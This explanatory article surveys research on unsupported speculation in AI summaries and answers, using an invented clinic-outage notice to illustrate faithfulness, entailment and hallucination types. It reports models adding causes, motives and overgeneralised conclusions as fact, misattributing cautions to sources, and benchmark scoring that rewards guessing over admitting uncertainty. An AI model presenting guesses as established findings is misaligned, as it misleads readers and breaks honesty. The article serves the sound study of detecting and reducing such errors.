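# Unsupported speculation in AI summaries and answers: causes, detection and effects on trust

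## What is unsupported speculation in a summary or answer?

A language model that summarises a document, or answers a question from one, sometimes adds things that the document does not contain: a cause, a motive, someone's reaction, a wider conclusion. When such an addition is a guess and the text presents it as established, it is unsupported speculation. An invented example shows how little room it needs. The source reads:

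> The clinic's booking system was offline from 9:10 to 11:40 on Tuesday. Staff took bookings by phone. The supplier had installed an update on Monday night and is investigating.

The summary reads:

> The booking system was down for two and a half hours on Tuesday after a faulty update, leaving patients frustrated.

A reader could check five claims in that sentence separately. The claim that the booking system was down on Tuesday appears almost word for word in the source. The figure of two and a half hours does not appear there, but it follows by arithmetic from 9:10 and 11:40, so anyone who accepts the source has to accept the figure too. The claim that an update came before the outage also follows from the source, since the update was on Monday night and the outage was on Tuesday morning.

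The first problem is the word "faulty". The failure came the morning after Monday night's update, which is a reason to suspect the update. A broken server or an expired licence would also fit those facts, and the supplier was still investigating, which suggests that nobody had established the cause. The summary omits the investigation and states that the update was faulty. That word will also lead most readers to take "after" to mean "because of".

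The claim that patients were frustrated has even less support. The source doesn't mention patients, and its one relevant detail, that staff took bookings by phone, gives some reason to think the morning went tolerably well. Patients may have been annoyed, but a reader couldn't learn that from the source's three sentences.

A model writes a summary or answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, selects one, appends it and repeats. It starts from a prompt, which contains the user's instruction and either the whole source or passages that a search step has selected. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tried both approaches on documents about the proposed American ban on TikTok. Gemini received up to 300 documents, about 923,000 tokens, in a single prompt, while ChatGPT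 and NotebookLM retrieved passages.

### Source, claim and entailment

The source is the document or set of documents that a summary or answer should be based on. A claim is a single statement in the model's text that a reader can check separately from the rest.

The verdict depends on how much text each label covers. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, had annotators label each of 2,044 summary sentences as a whole. Under that scheme, the clinic summary would get a single bad mark, although three of its five claims are sound. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had annotators mark shorter stretches of text, so "faulty" and "leaving patients frustrated" could each get their own label.

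The source entails the duration but not the cause. A source entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the source is true. Ding and colleagues write this as D ⊨ s, where D is the document and s is a sentence of the summary, and distinguish two kinds of support. Support is explicit if D entails s and every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D. It is implicit if D entails s without such a match, as with the two and a half hours.

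If D does not entail s, it either contradicts s (D ⊨ ¬s) or leaves the matter open. Researchers in natural language inference, the task of sorting pairs of texts by their logical relation, call the open case "neutral". The claims that the update was faulty and that the patients were frustrated are both neutral. Ding and colleagues count a neutral sentence as fabricated unless the document and general knowledge together establish it. General knowledge does not establish that the update was faulty. Even if most failures on the morning after an update came from the update, this one might have had another cause, and entailment requires more than high probability.

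Some guesses have more support than others. It is at least reasonable to suspect the update. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) uses the term "circumstantial inference" for this kind of addition, which is plausible from hints but has no direct evidence. The guess about the patients' mood lacks even hints.

### Faithfulness and factuality

A summary or answer is faithful if it agrees with its source and factual if it agrees with the world, so it can be one without being the other. "Hallucination", the usual word for a model's errors, covers failures of both kinds. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses the word broadly, for content that is factually incorrect, self-contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. Bao and colleagues separate the two meanings and use it only for unfaithfulness. In their example,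 a passage claims that water has a smell, so a summary containing "water is odorless" is a hallucination even though the statement is true.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, a user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true but unfaithful, because it contradicts the document.

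The clinic summary can be right by luck in the same way. Suppose the supplier finishes its investigation on Friday and finds that the update was to blame. The claim about the cause is then factual but still unfaithful, because even a careful reader could not have drawn that conclusion from the source. Or suppose that a clerk misread the clock and the system came back at 11:10. Then "two and a half hours" is false but still faithful, because the mistake came from the source.

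The distinction matters even when the guess comes true, because a reader who asks for a summary usually wants to know what the document contains, and may not have it to hand. Judging factuality also takes different evidence from judging faithfulness. Bang and colleagues argue that a checker needs some authority outside the model to judge factuality, and people may dispute what that authority is. To judge faithfulness, a checker needs only the source and the summary. An editor with the clinic's notice could have struck out "faulty" within a minute on Tuesday afternoon, when nobody could yet have said whether it was true.

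Researchers disagree about whether true additions do any harm. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article described how the Conservative Party chose Zac Goldsmith as its candidate for mayor of London, but did not give the year of the election. A model's summary named a nonexistent "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", but it also correctly added "2016". Maynez and colleagues call a correct addition like this a factual hallucination, and they accept it if it improves the summary and agrees with the document and with background knowledge. People also draw on what they know when they write summaries, and the BBC's journalists often wrote introductory sentences containing true information that was not in the rest of the article.

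Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) apply a stricter standard in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They compared models' summaries with the original scientific texts to judge whether the summaries represented them faithfully. They hold that when a user asks only for a summary, any conclusion broader than the original's is a problem.

The clinic's "faulty update" is unacceptable on either view. Maynez and colleagues allow a summary to use background knowledge, such as the year of an election. Nobody yet knew the cause of Tuesday's outage, so the summary could not have drawn it from background knowledge.

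### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

*Large Language Models Hallucination*, a 2025 survey, still uses an older division of hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add content that a reader cannot verify against it. "The clinic could take no bookings on Tuesday morning" would be intrinsic, because staff took them by phone, while "leaving patients frustrated" is extrinsic.

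Speculation belongs with the extrinsic kind because a guess about an open question does not contradict the source. *Valuable Hallucinations* (2025) also counts what a model "speculates" without supporting data as extrinsic, though it focuses on the new ideas that such content might inspire. Not all extrinsic content is speculation, however. One of the models that Maynez and colleagues tested changed Zac Goldsmith's name to "Nigel Goldsmith". "Nigel" is extrinsic because the name appears nowhere in the article, but it is hardly a conjecture. A speculative addition interprets, by explaining an event or telling the reader what somebody felt or what a finding means.

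Three differences in usage can mislead anyone who reads the research papers side by side.

Maynez and colleagues originally classified hallucinations by where the material came from. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misused terms and facts from the document. For example, a model wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" about an article that mentioned Khan and the office of mayor but did not confirm that Khan had ever held it. The clinic's faulty update is a borderline case under that test, because the update is in the source and only the blame is new. Under the later test, which separates contradictions from additions, the claim is clearly an addition because the source does not rule out a faulty update.

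Bao and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination as content that is neither supported by the passage, nor inferable from it, nor factual. Because the definition depends on factuality, the label on "faulty" could change when the supplier reports, even if neither text changes.

*HalluLens* differs most from the older usage. It uses "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the model's training data, the text from which the model learned, and "intrinsic" for anything that departs from the input, including unsupported additions. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) also ties "extrinsic" to training data. The added detail about frustrated patients is therefore an extrinsic hallucination under the older definitions and an intrinsic one under the newer ones. A figure for "intrinsic hallucination" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which definition was used. The older definitions are more useful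 for describing additions to a source because they distinguish guesses from contradictions.

### The main forms

**Added cause.** In the standard case, such as the faulty update, the source mentions two events side by side and the summary says that one caused the other. This is common enough in medicine to have its own category. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check notes that a model had written from transcripts of consultations. They use the label "causality" for cases where the model speculates about the cause of a condition without explicit support in the text. For example, if a patient mentioned a headache and, some minutes later, a new job, a note that said "headache due to work stress" would belong in this category.

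An **added motive or reaction** is an unsupported claim about what people wanted or felt, as with the clinic's patients. Hagar and colleagues found a more serious example in their TikTok material. ChatGPT presented a possible ban as American lawmakers' reciprocal response to Chinese policy, but the document it cited contained no such claim. Readers could easily believe that a legislature would retaliate, and the added motive changes the story from a dispute over one app to part of a quarrel between two states.

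**Added description of a document or its audience.** A model may also invent facts about the source itself. In the same tests, models described an article as "written for a general audience" and a court filing as "intended for legal practitioners", with no basis in either text. In the clinic example, a summary might open with "In an apology to patients", although the three sentences contain no apology and do not identify their author or audience. Readers use such a phrase to decide how much weight to give the rest of the summary, even though it looks harmless.

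**Attribution drift** is the change of someone's stated opinion into a plain statement of fact. Hagar and colleagues saw a senator's opinion from a hearing turn into an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. Similarly, if the clinic's notice had continued, "The practice manager blames the update," a summary might say, "The update caused the outage." That summary would add no new idea, but it would omit that this was the manager's opinion. It would be unfaithful because the notice entails only that the manager blames the update, not that the manager is right. A vague hedge does not fix this. Models sometimes wrote that something "is seen as" a danger, without saying who sees it that way.

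A summary **overgeneralises** when it states a conclusion for more people, cases or times than the source covers. For example, "The clinic's booking system goes down after updates" is an overgeneralisation if the source describes only one such outage, on a Tuesday. Peters and Chin-Yee look for three changes in summaries of research: a finding about a specific group becomes a statement about a whole category, the past tense becomes the present, or a description becomes a recommendation. One abstract in their sample reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, at a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with placebo, and added a claim about safety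 that is not in the conclusion described above. The drug may well be safe and effective, but Peters and Chin-Yee counted any conclusion that went beyond the one in the original text as an overgeneralisation, without trying to find out whether it was warranted.

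## Where does fair inference end and speculation begin?

A rule that a summary may contain only what its source entails would exclude "faulty update" and "leaving patients frustrated", but also additions that hardly any reader would mind. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018), a philosophical review of what it means for one text to follow from another, gives an example. A person who reads that there are Algerians in Paris can safely conclude that there are Algerians in France, because they know that Paris is in France, although the source doesn't state it. A usable rule therefore has to allow some general knowledge.

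### Four relations between a claim and its source

Let s be a claim, D the source and E general knowledge, meaning facts most readers already know. Unless D contradicts s, one of four relations holds among them.

| Relation | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D entails s | Entailed claim | "The system was down for two and a half hours." |
| D does not entail s, but D and E together do | Outside-knowledge addition | "The clinic is in England" (if the notice gave an address in Leeds) |
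| D makes s likely, but D and E together do not establish it | Circumstantial inference | "The update was faulty." |
| D gives s no support | Bare guess | "Patients were frustrated." |

The clinic summary contains no addition from outside knowledge, so the table uses a hypothetical address as its example. A real example is the year "2016", which a model added to the BBC's article about Zac Goldsmith. Anyone who knew when London elected its mayors could have supplied it.

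D and E settle whether an outside-knowledge addition is true, but they don't settle a circumstantial inference, even when they make it very probable. Korman and colleagues imagine that John has entered a raffle with a million tickets. A reader who knows only this should be almost certain that John lost, but can't conclude outright that he did, because somebody wins and nothing in the text rules out John. The case against the clinic's update is far weaker than the case that John lost.

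Guidelines for annotators are sometimes more lenient. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which concerns models' answers about images, instructs annotators to accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, but to mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach. The tower leaves some doubt, since Las Vegas has a half-size copy, but few people would call the Paris answer speculation.

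There is also no sharp line between circumstantial inferences and bare guesses. The outage notice arguably gives the claim about patients a little support, because frustration is more likely during an outage than on a normal morning. But the same would be true of any outage at any clinic, and the phone bookings are evidence against the claim.

### The "according to the source" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test called Attributable to Identified Sources, which annotators can apply without formal logic. A system supplies a sentence s and the passages P that should support it. The annotator puts "according to P" in front of s, and s passes if a "generic hearer" would affirm the result with a chosen level of confidence.

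A sentence's meaning often depends on what came before it, so the annotator first has to work out the full claim. In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers that he was 25. The claim to test is then that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that says he was born on 25 February 1943 and the album was released in November 1968 supports this claim, because the reader only has to subtract the dates.

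The test gives sensible results for the clinic summary. The summary can accurately say that, according to the notice, the system was down for two and a half hours. It would be inaccurate to add that, according to the notice, the update was faulty, and the person who wrote the notice could fairly complain. The test also detects attribution drift. If the notice had given only the practice manager's opinion, "according to the notice, the update caused the outage" would be inaccurate.

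Its weak point is the generic hearer. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators differ in culture and expertise, and they give an example where this could matter. A passage lists the running times of three films: 178 minutes for the theatrical edition of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, 179 for *The Two Towers* and 201 for *The Return of the King*. These add up to 558 minutes, but to conclude that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts that long, the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to theatrical editions, though the passage specifies the edition only for the first.

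Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond the text. Annotators first read each output without its source, because people who can see the source tend to forgive vague sentences and fill in the gaps. Five people judged each example, and the majority decided. An output failed if any part of it was unsupported, or if its wording misled or left out important context. Under these rules, the clinic summary would fail for the word "faulty" alone. The annotators were nine people on one team in Hyderabad, so their majority judgment only roughly represents that of the generic hearer.

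### Logic or the ordinary reader?

The appeal to a typical reader goes back to the mid-2000s, when Dagan and colleagues needed a working definition of textual inference for a series of research contests. They defined a text as supporting a conclusion if someone reading it would typically infer that the conclusion was most likely true, assuming an ordinary grasp of the language and background knowledge. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) describes the argument that followed.

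Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch objected in 2005 that the definition was too loose. They wanted it to limit how much world knowledge could enter an inference, and to separate entailment from implicature, which is what a sentence suggests without requiring it. Some implicatures come from a particular word, such as "but", which suggests a contrast. Others are conversational, meaning the hearer works them out from the speaker's choice to say one thing rather than another. Korman and colleagues give the example "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived". Nearly everyone will conclude that some passengers died, though the sentence would still be true if all of them had lived.

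Manning replied in 2006 that researchers should not prescribe which inferences a text justifies. He argued that the task should come naturally to untrained people, and that software should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. The two sides did agree that "inference" was a better name for the task than "entailment". Pavlick and Kwiatkowski report that the field never formally settled the dispute but drifted towards Manning's side, as researchers built large datasets from people's natural judgements with few strict guidelines.

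The clinic's notice about the outage mentions the update in the same sentence as the investigation, and a reader may well ask why it would do so unless the clinic suspected the update. "The clinic suspects the update" is therefore a reasonable conversational implicature. Zaenen and her colleagues would want an annotator to record it as an implicature, separate from the entailed claims. Manning would be content to count it as something that readers infer. Under either approach, concluding that "the update was faulty" requires a further step, from a suspicion to a fact.

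Many hurried readers would take that step anyway. This is a problem for a standard based on what readers actually infer, because a summary that jumped to the same conclusions would pass. A strictly logical standard has the opposite fault, since it would reject the inference about the Algerians in France.

Korman and colleagues propose an intermediate standard, under which a text supports a conclusion if a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring it, whether or not readers do infer it. Few people who read that Charles enjoyed a relaxing bath would conclude that he has no morbid fear of bathing, but the inference would be justified. In the raffle example, readers do conclude that John probably lost, but they have no justification for dropping "probably". Their standard is also relative to a group of readers. A chemist who reads that ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green can infer that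 FeSO₄·7H₂O is green, knowing that these are two names for one compound, but most other people can't.

This position suits summaries better than either of the older ones because it depends on whether a reader with the source could defend the conclusion. It also takes the intended readers into account, so a summary for engineers can leave out explanations that patients would need. But people may still disagree about what counts as "justified".

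Pavlick and Kwiatkowski measured how much people disagree. They took 500 pairs of short sentences from five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 people. Each person assumed the first sentence was true and used a slider to rate how likely the second was, from definitely false to definitely true. After the researchers removed unreliable raters and unusable pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

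If people disagreed only through carelessness, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve around the right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted each pair's ratings with one bell curve, then with a mixture that could contain several, and checked which better predicted ten held-back ratings. For about 20% of the pairs, the mixture contained a second curve with substantial weight. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

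Most pairs had one agreed answer. The researchers chose the pairs to cover a wide range of inferences, so 20% is not an estimate of how often people would disagree about sentences in summaries.

People disagreed more when they had more context. In a smaller experiment, the variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people saw single words, 0.41 when they saw sentences and 0.56 when they saw a whole paragraph. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which might explain some of the increase. But tiredness should scatter the ratings rather than sort people into two camps, and the evidence for separate camps was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words. Someone who checks a summary usually has much more than a paragraph to read, so a careful checker should expect other careful people to disagree in some cases.

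### Circumstantial inference in conversations

Ferracane and colleagues introduced the category of circumstantial inference in 2024, when they studied how models summarise everyday conversations. They based it on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, under which cooperative speakers give as much information as their listeners need and no more. Speakers therefore leave out what they both know, and anyone who summarises the conversation for an outsider has to decide whether to put it back.

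In Ferracane and colleagues' main example, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late. She asks about Johnny, and they argue about who will collect him from kindergarten, which is Greg's job on Tuesdays. Neither says how Johnny is related to them, but GPT-4's summary calls him "their son". He probably is, and parents would have no reason to mention it to each other, but he could also be a grandson or a nephew in their care. The inference in a second example is weaker. Cameron calls Peyton "Honey" while explaining why a video game will have to wait, and the summary calls Peyton "their daughter". Ferracane and colleagues find this plausible too, although "Honey" would suit a partner equally well.

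Grice's maxim does not justify the clinic model's inference about the cause. A couple can leave out a fact because they both know it, but a clinic writes a notice for people who were not there. If its staff had known the cause, they would have had good reason to include it, so its absence suggests that they did not know.

In the study, GPT-4 (a 2023 version) and Alpaca-13B (a small open model from the same year) summarized conversations from two collections, one of text chats written by linguists and one of real spoken dialogues. Two linguists hired as fact-checkers marked the shortest stretches of the summaries that misrepresented the conversation or added something without evidence. Their instructions exempted common knowledge and logical inference, so they should not have marked claims that logically followed from the conversation or additions from ordinary outside knowledge. One of the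 researchers, an expert linguist, then sorted the marked stretches by type.

About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one inconsistency. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the two language models' errors, against 1% for BART, an older and smaller model trained on example summaries. Logical errors, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced negation, made up more than half of the older models' errors and 17% of the language models'. This error breakdown does not show how many summaries contained a circumstantial inference, and only one person classified the errors. The models are also several generations out of date, so the figures are best read as a record of when mistakes in summaries began to look less like misreading and more like interpretation. Mistakes of the newer kind were also harder to catch with the error-detecting software of the time.

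Ferracane and colleagues thought some of these inferences could be acceptable. They argued that calling Johnny "their son" in a summary of a casual conversation may be reasonable and even useful. But if a doctor and a patient discuss blood sugar, a note that adds diabetes could do harm. People discuss blood sugar for many reasons, and the next doctor who reads the record would see a diagnosis that nobody had made.

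Later rules for clinical text handle this risk differently. In *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, Abridge (2025) grades claims on a scale from directly supported to contradicted, and splits circumstantial support into "reasonable inference" and "questionable inference". Abridge sells software that writes clinical notes, and Ferracane and Lipton were both working there at the time of the 2024 study. A separate scale grades how serious it would be to include an unsupported claim, so two equally plausible guesses, one about a patient's family and one about a diagnosis, can be treated differently.

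*AgenticSum* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Under its prompt, an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's text) accepts only what the clinical document states explicitly and unambiguously, and counts anything that needs inference, clinical reasoning or medical knowledge as unsupported. Taken literally, this rule would reject even "two and a half hours", which needs a subtraction. It will flag many harmless sentences, but the judge doesn't have to decide which inferences are reasonable, the kind of judgment on which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters often disagreed.

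### Where a claim comes from and whether it is correct

A single scale of support mixes two questions, whether a claim came from the source and whether it is correct. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) separates them. In this benchmark, a program calculates a short "brief" of figures about the area within walking distance of a point on a map, and a model answers questions about the place. The model may use general knowledge for anything the brief doesn't cover, but must not contradict the brief. Perez breaks each answer into claims and first labels each one by whether it could have come from the brief alone or adds outside information. Claims from the brief are then judged correct or incorrect against the brief, and outside claims against the world, as far as they can be checked.

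An invented passage about central Paris illustrates the four labels. The brief gives 8,440 residents, so a sentence that repeats the figure is "brief-true". The phrase "over 90 restaurants" is "brief-false" because the brief lists 79. The passage also calls the area one of the liveliest corners of the Marais. This is "recall" because the brief doesn't name the neighbourhood, but its coordinates lie there. The passage also mentions three metro stations. The brief contains nothing about transport and the number has no other support, so Perez labels it a hallucination. An ordinary score would count both the misread restaurant figure and the invented metro figure as errors, without distinguishing between them.

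Under this scheme, the "faulty update" claim in the clinic example would count as a hallucination on Tuesday, when nobody could verify it, but as recall if the supplier confirmed it on Friday. Either label would show that the claim did not come from the notice.

Checkers find it harder to agree on where a claim comes from than on whether it is acceptable. Perez compared a human annotator's labels with those of an LLM judge, Claude Fable 5.1, on 2,203 claims and found that they matched for 85.0%. The largest group of disagreements, 88 of 330, involved generic or hedged statements such as "convenience stores offer limited fresh produce". The human treated these as fair inferences from the brief, and the judge treated them as general knowledge. Agreement rose to 91.6% when Perez merged the labels into "acceptable" and "error", because the two sometimes accepted the same claim but disagreed about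 its source.

### When extrapolation is legitimate

A summary or answer can legitimately include a claim that goes beyond what the source establishes if the request invites it, the text marks it as an inference, the reader can see what evidence it rests on, and the wording is no stronger than that evidence.

The request sets the scope of the answer. Somebody who asks for a summary of the clinic's notice is asking for a shorter notice, not a diagnosis. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about hallucination in general, noting that any content without a basis in the input is unwanted in translation or faithful summarisation, while other tasks may allow more.

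Marking a statement as an inference changes what the writer is claiming. The annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a contest in detecting models' false statements, counted an unsupported claim as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact. If a model gave a wrong answer but expressed uncertainty, they recorded an ordinary error, which they treated as less serious.

A model could also attach "may" to any bare guess, and a claim as weak as "Patients may have been frustrated" is almost impossible to refute. Writers therefore need to show the basis for an inference. A writer who tried to do so for the patients' frustration would find nothing in the notice to cite. Readers then need to check that the basis supports the claim. In one of Perez's tests, a user insisted that hardly anyone lived in Hanoi's Old Quarter. The brief recorded 7,131 residents in a very dense area and included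 a general caution that resident counts can be very low in commercial districts. Models rewrote the caution as a fact about this district and attributed it to the brief.

An inference can be stated too strongly or too weakly for its evidence. If we know only that John was very unlikely to win a raffle, "John almost certainly lost" is about right. "John lost" overstates the evidence, and "John may have lost" understates it.

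In the sentence "The update may have caused the outage, but the note does not say so," the first half alone would fail Rashkin and colleagues' test, because the notice contains no opinion about the cause. The second half fixes this by making clear that the idea comes from somewhere else. "May" suits the evidence, but the sentence gives no basis for the suspicion because it leaves out that the failure came the morning after the update. It also adds speculation that a request for a plain summary doesn't call for. A better version is "The system went down the morning after an update, and the supplier is investigating." This includes the reason for suspicion and shows that the matter is still open, and all of it follows from the notice.

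Suppose an analyst gives the same notice to a model and asks for likely causes. The notice gives no cause, so an answer limited to it would be useless. A good answer could list the update first, because of the timing, and add that a broken server or an expired licence would also fit. It should mention that the supplier is still investigating. If it ranks the update as the most likely cause, it should explain that the ranking depends on general experience of how often updates break software, which the notice does not cover. The request still would not justify writing "A faulty update caused the outage", because that presents one of the possibilities the analyst asked for as a finding.

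## Why do models add explanations that the source does not give?

Researchers have traced unsupported additions to the text models learn from, the way developers grade models, the preferences of the people and software that rate answers, and the knowledge models store during training. These causes can act together. In the clinic example, the model may have learned from thousands of reports of updates breaking systems, and later training may have favoured summaries that sounded complete. Most of the experiments measured errors in general, so the evidence about added explanations is often indirect.

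### Training text

The summarisers of the late 2010s learned from articles paired with human summaries, and many of those summaries were unfaithful to the articles. The BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues studied come from XSum, a collection of 226,711 articles, each paired with its journalist-written introductory sentence. Three annotators checked the sentences for 500 of these articles and marked any words that the article did not support. In 76.9% of the sentences, all three marked at least one of the same words. Some 73.1% of the sentences added information that was not in the article (extrinsic additions), and 7.4% misrepresented what the article said (intrinsic errors).

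The journalists had done nothing wrong, since XSum simply treats each article's opening sentence as a summary of the rest.

A model that learns from such pairs also learns to add things. Training adjusts the model to raise the sum

log p(w₁ | D) + log p(w₂ | D, w₁) + log p(w₃ | D, w₁, w₂) + …

where D is the article and w₁, w₂, w₃ are the words of the human summary. Nothing in this sum depends on whether D supports a word. If the journalist wrote "2016" and the article never gives the year, training still makes "2016" more likely. After some 204,000 training pairs, a model can learn that summaries usually contain a year, a full name or a job title, whether or not the article supplies one.

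Between 73.1% and 79.3% of the summaries from each of the four models that Maynez and colleagues tested were unfaithful, close to the rate for the journalists' summaries. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but over 90% of the best model's additions were false. The models had learned to add details as the journalists did, but they lacked the journalists' information about the events.

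*FEQA* (2020) supports this account by comparing models trained on two datasets. Models trained on XSum were much less faithful than those trained on CNN/DM, a news collection whose summaries stay close to the articles' wording. Two kinds of model made faithfulness errors in more than half of their sentences after training on XSum. XSum models more often added material, while CNN/DM models more often contradicted the article. The articles in the two datasets also differ, so the difference in summaries may not fully explain these results.

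The training summaries can't be the whole cause either. Maynez and colleagues trained two models of the same design on the same XSum pairs of articles and summaries, but one had already been trained on a large body of general text. That model's summaries were faithful to the article 26.9% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the other model.

Current models learn from a far broader mix of text, so one flawed dataset can't explain what they add. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, offer a more general explanation that starts from abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for inferring a cause from its effect. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn might conclude that it rained, but a sprinkler could also have wet the lawn. Encyclopaedia articles, scientific papers and question-and-answer forums often describe something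 and then explain it. A model that learns to continue such text learns that an explanation tends to follow a description, and which causes usually go with which effects.

On this account, the clinic summary includes "faulty update" because a faulty update is a typical cause of a typical event. Floridi and colleagues use "over-abduction" for a model's tendency to explain something when a careful person would ask for more information.

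Floridi and colleagues make a conceptual argument and illustrate it with dialogues they wrote themselves. The user asks for an explanation in each one, so the dialogues don't show that a model will add a cause to a summary unprompted. But one does contain an unsupported addition. A user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The reply suggests a weak battery or thick oil, then concludes that "based on your description" the battery is most likely. The user has mentioned only the cold, which fits both causes. Floridi and colleagues attribute this conclusion to people's habit of listing possible causes in conversation and then choosing one.

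The explanation for added causes does not depend on the claim, argued through much of their paper, that models do not really reason. A model that reasoned well could still add causes if its training text usually did, and one that only predicted words would tend not to if it had learned from summaries that stayed within their sources. A direct test would train identical models on summaries with and without added causes, then count the causes in their output. *FEQA* comes closest to this, though it looked at unsupported content of every kind.

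Even training text without a single error would lead to some false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. They relate the task of writing valid statements to the task of judging whether a statement is valid:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

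The misjudgement rate is the share of statements that would be wrongly classified as valid or erroneous using the model's probabilities, when half the statements are valid and half are random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining tends to make it small.

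The result matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid answers to errors, |V|/|E|, is tiny, and no rule helps the model tell right dates from wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

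A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but its output would look unlike its training text, which usually gives an answer, and δ would be large. Similarly, if reports of outages usually include a cause, a model that imitates them may usually include one too, even when it has no way to get it right. The theorem concerns true and false statements, though, and does not cover faithfulness to a document in the prompt. It also applies only to pretraining, and developers train their models further before releasing them.

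### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers compare versions of a model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by answering and none by abstaining. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right.

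A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining still earns 0. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)L

so answering pays only if p > (1 − p)L. An examiner who wants models to answer only above some level of confidence t can set L = t/(1 − t). The condition then becomes

p > (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t.

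For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 80% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty as 2, but the later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), gives the correct figure.

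The 2026 version adds an experiment on how grading can discourage a safeguard. Four models answered 4,326 short factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA. In a second condition, each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of the questions, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 lost accuracy too, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models.

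The mathematics is sound, and the experiment shows that the incentive to guess exists. The experiment doesn't show how much of the guessing in released models comes from that incentive. Measuring this would require training similar models under different scoring rules. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain-language account of the research, accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but argues that most of them encourage guessing.

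Models can respond to a different incentive when told about it. Kalai and colleagues added a line to each question that offered credit for abstaining, and the models abstained more often as the credit rose. This counts against Floridi and colleagues' suggestion that a model cannot "resist" explaining. But the models still answered too often. With an error penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

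The result carries over fairly well to questions about a document. Suppose a benchmark supplies the clinic's notice and asks what caused the outage, and the answer key lists "a faulty update". A model can earn the point by guessing correctly but gets nothing for answering that the notice gives no cause. Kalai and colleagues point out that a search tool does not solve this, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds no clear answer. The incentive to guess disappears only if the answer key counts "the notice gives no cause" as correct.

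Summaries are different because a summary can leave out the cause without abstaining. "The booking system was down for two and a half hours on Tuesday" is a good summary. A grader who checked only faithfulness would give it full marks, and adding "after a faulty update" could only lower its score. Kalai and colleagues also count only falsehoods as errors, so their argument does not cover unsupported additions that happen to be true.

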